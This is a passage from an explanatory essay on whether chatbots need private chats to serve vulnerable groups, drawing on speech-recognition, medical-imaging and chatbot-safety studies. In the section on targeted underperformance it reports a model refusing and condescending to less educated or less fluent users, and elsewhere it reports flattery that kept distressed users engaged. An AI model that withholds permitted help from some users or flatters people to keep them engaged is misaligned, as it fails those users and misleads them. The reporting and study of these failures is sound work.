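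The smallest project involved one person, Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy. He recorded a few hundred sentences and used them to fine-tune Whisper, OpenAI's publicly available speech recognition model. Condado and Lobo (2026) report the results in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*.

| Recordings added | People tested | Errors before | Errors after | Same starting model? |
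|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Euphonia | Mild speech disorder | 10.7% | 7.3% | Yes |
| Project Euphonia | Moderate speech disorder | 29.5% | 19.6% | Yes |
| Project Euphonia | Severe speech disorder | 48.1% | 31.3% | Yes |
| Speech Accessibility Project | Mostly people with Parkinson's | 17.8% | 8.1% | No |
| Children's competition | Children | 32.0% | 23.5% | Yes |
| Condado's own | Condado | 30% | 12% | Yes |

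The error rate of Google's model for typical US English stayed at 13.5%, probably because the new recordings were only about 1% of the speech in that stage of training. Giving those recordings the highest weight setting raised the error rate for people with mild disorders to 15.1%, which was worse than with no new recordings.

The Speech Accessibility Project result is harder to interpret because the winning team didn't start from the baseline model that produced the "before" figure. The third-placed team did start from that baseline model and reached 10.5%, so the recordings probably explain most of the improvement, although the team also changed how it prepared the audio and cleaned up the output.

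A transcript with a lower error rate can be less useful. In the competition, one speaker asked "how do you spell exercise". One system transcribed this as "how do you feel exercise", which has an error rate of 20%. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which keeps the meaning but has an error rate of 40%. The organisers therefore also scored how well transcripts preserved the meaning, and the winning team led on that measure too.

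### People whom the new recordings helped least

Average results for a vulnerable group can hide how well a model serves smaller groups within it. People with Parkinson's supplied 73% of the training audio in the Speech Accessibility Project competition, because the project recruited them first. The final test included too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or a stroke for the organisers to report their results separately. The project has since grown to 959 speakers, according to *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026).

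Speech recognition also remains less accurate for young children. The organisers of DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* competition retrained a model on more data and released it. According to the competition page, it gets 5% of words wrong for speakers aged 12 and over, 11% at ages 5 to 7, and 31% at ages 3 and 4. Background noise was another problem. In the winner's test of Parakeet, training on children's recordings reduced the error rate in noisy classrooms only from 56.8% to 56.1%.

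Improvements on one set of recordings may not carry over to another. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) tested fine-tuned models on two sets of Dutch recordings. The lowest error rate was 5.5% on one set and 70.4% on the other. A company that reported only the first figure could mislead readers about how well its model transcribes Dutch children's speech.

### Why speech recordings differ from private chats

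Most of these recordings contain little that their speakers would want to hide. Project Euphonia's participants repeated phrases from a screen, such as commands for home devices. A recording of someone asking for the lights to be turned off can teach a model how that person speaks without revealing what troubles them. But the voice itself can identify the person and may show that they have an illness. Google does not publish the recordings because the participants' written consent does not allow it.

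Tobin and colleagues also tested their model on spontaneous conversation from 29 people with speech disorders. Errors fell by 26%, compared with 33% on scripted phrases, so most of the benefit of training on scripted phrases carried over to ordinary talk. The researchers did not need private conversations to train the model.

Condado gave away even less, because he trained and runs the system on his own equipment and no recording leaves it. An app he built now repeats his words in a synthetic voice for people who can't understand him. He and Lobo estimate that others could do the same with a few hours of recordings and a couple of days of computing. But Tobin and colleagues point out that making recordings is difficult for people whose condition affects their reading, movement, thinking or stamina. A general model that already recognises disordered speech would be more useful for them.

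Small models can also help keep speech on a device. *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (2025) reports that fine-tuning three small versions of Whisper on children's speech cut their errors by 36 to 55%.

Speech recognition is only partly comparable to chatbots. It has to learn how someone talks, which people can demonstrate with any sentence. A chatbot may also need to learn what people in a group tend to ask, leave out or misunderstand, which scripted phrases won't show. The teenager who types abbreviations on a communication device could supply useful data by typing messages a researcher chose, but the bus driver with Fabry disease could not, because the unusual part of his message was the situation he described.

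### Children missing from medical images

Medical imaging models can also be trained almost entirely on adults. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), from Cincinnati Children's, a US hospital, describes a review of more than 200 public collections of medical images. Children accounted for 6,026 of the 512,608 records with a known age, or 1.2%.

The hospital compares this with children's 22% share of the US population, but children have fewer scans than adults. An earlier version of the study, Erdman, Heller and colleagues' *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (2025), provides a fairer comparison, reporting that children had 4% of the imaging examinations at seven US healthcare systems. By that standard, children are still underrepresented in the public collections, but by a factor of about three rather than nearly twenty.

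Erdman and colleagues also trained four models to detect enlarged hearts, each on a different collection of mostly adult chest X-rays, and tested them on X-rays of healthy children aged 10 or under. The younger the child, the more often the models wrongly reported an enlarged heart. A young child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so a healthy toddler's X-ray can look like that of an adult with an enlarged heart. All four models made this mistake, and adjusting the contrast of the images didn't correct it.

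Other tools show similar losses. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that used unmodified adult-trained tools on children, and all but two reported worse results. One model found 95.5% of small growths in adults' lungs but 53.1% in children's. Another study scored how closely a model's outlines of organs matched experts' outlines, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect overlap). Scores were 0.80 to 0.92 for adults but 0.07 to 0.65 for children aged up to 2.

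Training on children's scans usually helped. In the organ study, a model trained on scans of both adults and children did about as well on children as one trained only on children's scans, so developers may not need to collect enough children's scans to train a separate model.

Some of the losses probably have nothing to do with age, because the adult and child scans often came from different hospitals, and most models do worse at a new hospital whoever the patients are. The size of the loss also varies with the task. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics*, trained a model on adults' X-rays to recognise pneumonia. Its AUROC was 0.95 for adults and 0.82 for children, and they considered the result for children good enough to be useful.

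Hospitals can sometimes reduce errors without new data. In one study from the review, a commercial tool for reading chest X-rays was 87.5% accurate in children. Accuracy rose to 96.9% when the researchers ignored the tool's findings on heart size and excluded children under 2. Limiting the tool in this way makes it safer for older children but leaves the youngest without it. Similarly, a chatbot company could refuse to answer young children's medical questions, but then it would not serve them at all.

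Regulators and hospitals often cannot tell whether a tool works for children. Laborie and colleagues cite a study of 149 AI medical devices that US regulators had cleared with labels for use in children. Only 28 of the developers reported testing on data that included children, and for 99 devices there was no information on whether such testing had been done.

Missing ages make the problem harder to detect. Erdman and colleagues found eight collections whose makers reused older data but left out the patients' ages it contained. A chatbot company that masks ages to protect privacy would create the same difficulty. In the redacted copy of the driver's message, AGE replaces "41", so nobody could use that copy to check how the chatbot treats people of different ages. The company could record a broad age band separately, which would allow this check and reveal less than an exact age.

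### How current chatbots treat people in distress

Researchers can test how well a chatbot answers a group's questions, but they rarely know how much of the group's data it was trained on. A low score may therefore show that the chatbot serves the group badly without showing that missing data is the cause.

The most detailed recent test concerns suicide and self-harm. For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write the users' side of 718 conversations, list what a good reply to each should do, and give each item a weight. If a reply should recognise the danger (weight 20), suggest a helpline (10) and avoid lecturing (10), one that does everything except suggest a helpline scores 30 out of 40, or 75%.

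Of the 25 models tested, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%, and the median score was 71.4%. The median model scored 98.2% for not moralising and 94.5% for avoiding harmful content, but only 46.0% for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one step that would have connected the person to help or made them safer.

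The clinicians' replies scored 98.7%. A language model drafted these replies from the list of items and the clinicians then revised them, so a clinician who had not seen the list would probably score lower.

These results are more encouraging than earlier ones in some respects. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a 2025 test of six models by Santos and colleagues, who found that few consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so they cannot show how much models have improved. Both tests show that a reply can contain nothing harmful and still leave someone without help.

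The best model's score shows that a company can build a chatbot that handles most of these situations well, but not how the company did it or whether training on private chats is necessary. Meta trained on consumer chats by default in May 2025, so its users' conversations may have contributed to the score.

### Teenagers and disabled users

Tests for teenagers and disabled people have also found weaknesses. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on invented situations involving Chinese teenagers, and even the best gave some replies with negative scores. According to the paper, a good score would not show that a model is suitable for teenagers to use unsupervised.

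*AccessEval* (2025) compared answers to neutral questions with answers to questions that mentioned a disability. When the question mentioned a mobility impairment, answer quality fell by more than 42%. Many answers relied on outdated assumptions or failed to suggest suitable adjustments. Part of the fall may reflect harder questions, since planning a trip for a wheelchair user requires more knowledge, but the models still failed that user. The models tested are more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

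### Failures that more data might not fix

A model may be able to answer a question correctly and still not do so. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked three models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short description of the user before each question and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country.

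On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users described as less educated or less fluent in English. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the user was not described. It was sometimes condescending, and told one user that a question seemed beyond their life experience in a small village. Because the questions were the same for everyone, these users got worse answers even to questions the model could answer correctly.

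The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, which newer models have since replaced. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model wrote most of the user descriptions, which may have exaggerated the users' traits and therefore the results. The figures are weak evidence about today's chatbots, but the experiment shows why worse service doesn't prove that data is missing. The researchers suspect that biased training data and human raters both contributed to the worse service. If raters who know little about a topic reward answers that match their own beliefs, collecting more of their ratings could make the problem worse.

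In other cases the model has no information about who the user is. For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask and put them to 13 models. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 5 for qualities such as safety, emotional support and suitability for the child's age. The models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 when nothing indicated that the user was a child. Adding a sentence identifying the user as a child aged 7 to 11 raised every model's average above 3.8, and the best reached 4.98.

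The low scores are partly an effect of the test, because a reply that is too complicated for a nine-year-old may suit an adult, the model's default audience. But the improvement came without any new training. A company that already estimates users' ages, as OpenAI does, could pass the estimate to its chatbot. Using a child's estimated age to answer her better is much less intrusive than training on everything she wrote.

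Giving a model information about the user doesn't always help. In the 2026 paper on speech recognition, researchers tested whether models could use a clinical description of the speaker. After fine-tuning, one model did as well with a wrong description as with the right one, and a second gained only slightly from the right one. People with speech disorders seem to need models trained on voices like theirs.

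Knowing a user's age would not correct every failure with children. Arif and colleagues looked closely at 65 replies to children who might be at risk from a parent or relative. About a quarter told the child to talk to a parent or family member without excluding the person who might be causing the harm. Only 31% clearly suggested an adult who wasn't involved. A developer could correct this with examples written by child protection workers, who know what to tell such a child.

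### What clinicians achieved at OpenAI

OpenAI's October 2025 work with clinicians on distress, described earlier, is the best evidence of what experts can do for a widely used chatbot. OpenAI relied on the clinicians' answers and ratings, and on detailed guides to good and bad replies. Outside experts reviewed the guides. OpenAI measured the results in three ways.

| Type of conversation | Fall in poor replies in real use | Fall in poor replies according to clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests |
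|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide or self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The clinicians rated more than 1,800 replies and found smaller improvements than OpenAI estimated for real use. The figures are not directly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5. But OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its progress, so the automated scores may partly reflect how well the model learned the guides. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time.

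OpenAI does not say whether it trained the model on the real conversations it used to find and measure problems, so the results can't show how much training on private chats contributed to the model's performance.

Experts' work is slow and expensive, but using logs does not avoid it. A log records a user's question and an older model's reply, which may have been wrong, so someone still has to decide what the reply should have been. Speech recordings need checking too. Jiang, Tobin and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset*, report that people had reviewed 350,000 of Project Euphonia's 1.2 million recordings, correcting the transcripts and marking the sound quality.

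### How realistic simulated users are

Developers now usually test chatbots on dangerous subjects with invented users, who put nobody's privacy at risk and can be created in whatever number a test needs. *K-Bench* (2026), a mental health test, uses synthetic conversations that its developers validated and scoring that they calibrated against clinicians' judgements. The leading models were supportive and consistently assessed several kinds of risk, while weaker ones often failed to explore how much danger a person was in.

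But invented users may behave differently from real ones. In *DistressBench* the user's messages are fixed in advance, so they don't change with the chatbot's replies, whereas a real person might stop writing after a dismissive one. Most of the conversations are short, with at most five messages from the user. In a separate test, Rein and colleagues had testers try to provoke failures in one model in conversations of about 40 exchanges. Of the 20 conversations, 18 contained at least one serious lapse, most often flattery that kept the user engaged. Because the testers were trying to cause lapses, this rate doesn't measure how often lapses happen in ordinary use, but it does show that a short test can miss problems.

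Invented users may also state their problems too clearly. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of chatbot users with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, cites research in which models responded appropriately to questions that showed very high or very low risk of suicide, but differed from experts on those in between. Small differences in wording matter most in these intermediate cases, and a writer who imagines a patient may not reproduce those differences.

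Arif and colleagues based their questions on posts in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described what children had asked or done. This is a sensible way to avoid collecting children's chats, and a child psychologist found the questions realistic, but it also leaves out anything adults didn't notice. For example, the 14-year-old with narcolepsy told a chatbot that she had secretly stopped taking her tablets, so no parent could have posted about it.

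This seems to be the best argument for looking at real conversations, though not for training on all of them. A few donated chats could show where invented ones are unrealistic. The 344 chat logs that 11 teenagers supplied in the study described earlier would be far too few to train a large model, but enough for a researcher to notice, for example, that teenagers rarely state their age or that they mention self-harm halfway through a question about homework. The researcher could then simulate teenagers more realistically without copying anyone's words. Teenagers and disabled people could also help write the tests, and would probably spot unrealistic messages faster than a clinician would.

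### Using logs only to test models

A company can also keep real conversations only for testing. The organisers of the Speech Accessibility Project competition gave teams one set of recordings for training and kept the test recordings on a private server at a US supercomputing centre. Teams submitted their models to the server, which ran them and returned scores. An AI company could hold patients' donated chats in the same way and let outside researchers test new models on them.

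Real chats are useful for testing mainly because they show how often a model fails in ordinary use, which no invented test can do. OpenAI's estimates for real use relied on such data. A test set also needs far fewer people than a training set. About 300 questions would measure results for the group in the opening example to within 5 points, so a company could get them from volunteers instead of searching everyone's chats.

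### The experiment that would settle the question

Neither these chatbot studies nor the experiments on users' corrections described earlier trained the same model with and without a vulnerable group's chats to compare how well it served that group. The claim that private chats are necessary therefore rests mostly on an analogy with speech and medical images, where volunteers' recordings and research collections were enough to produce large improvements.

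A company could run the experiment with consenting users. To find out whether chats from people with epilepsy help, for example, it could train four copies of a model: one with no extra data, one with 5,000 chats from volunteers with epilepsy, one with 5,000 chats from other users, and one with 5,000 examples that neurologists and patients wrote together. It would test all four on questions from people with epilepsy who had contributed nothing to the training, as Tobin and colleagues did with speakers. Neurologists would judge the answers without knowing which copy produced them.

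The copy trained on other users' chats serves as a control, because any extra training might improve a model a little. The copy trained on written examples would show whether the volunteers' chats contain anything that experts and patients cannot supply on request. If the volunteers' chats did help, the company could repeat the test with strong privacy protection, which may reduce the benefit most for small groups.

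The results might differ between groups, so one experiment would not settle the question for all of them. For a disease as rare as Fabry, a company might not find enough volunteers for an experiment, and could then only ask a few patients to check whether expert-written examples had improved the answers.
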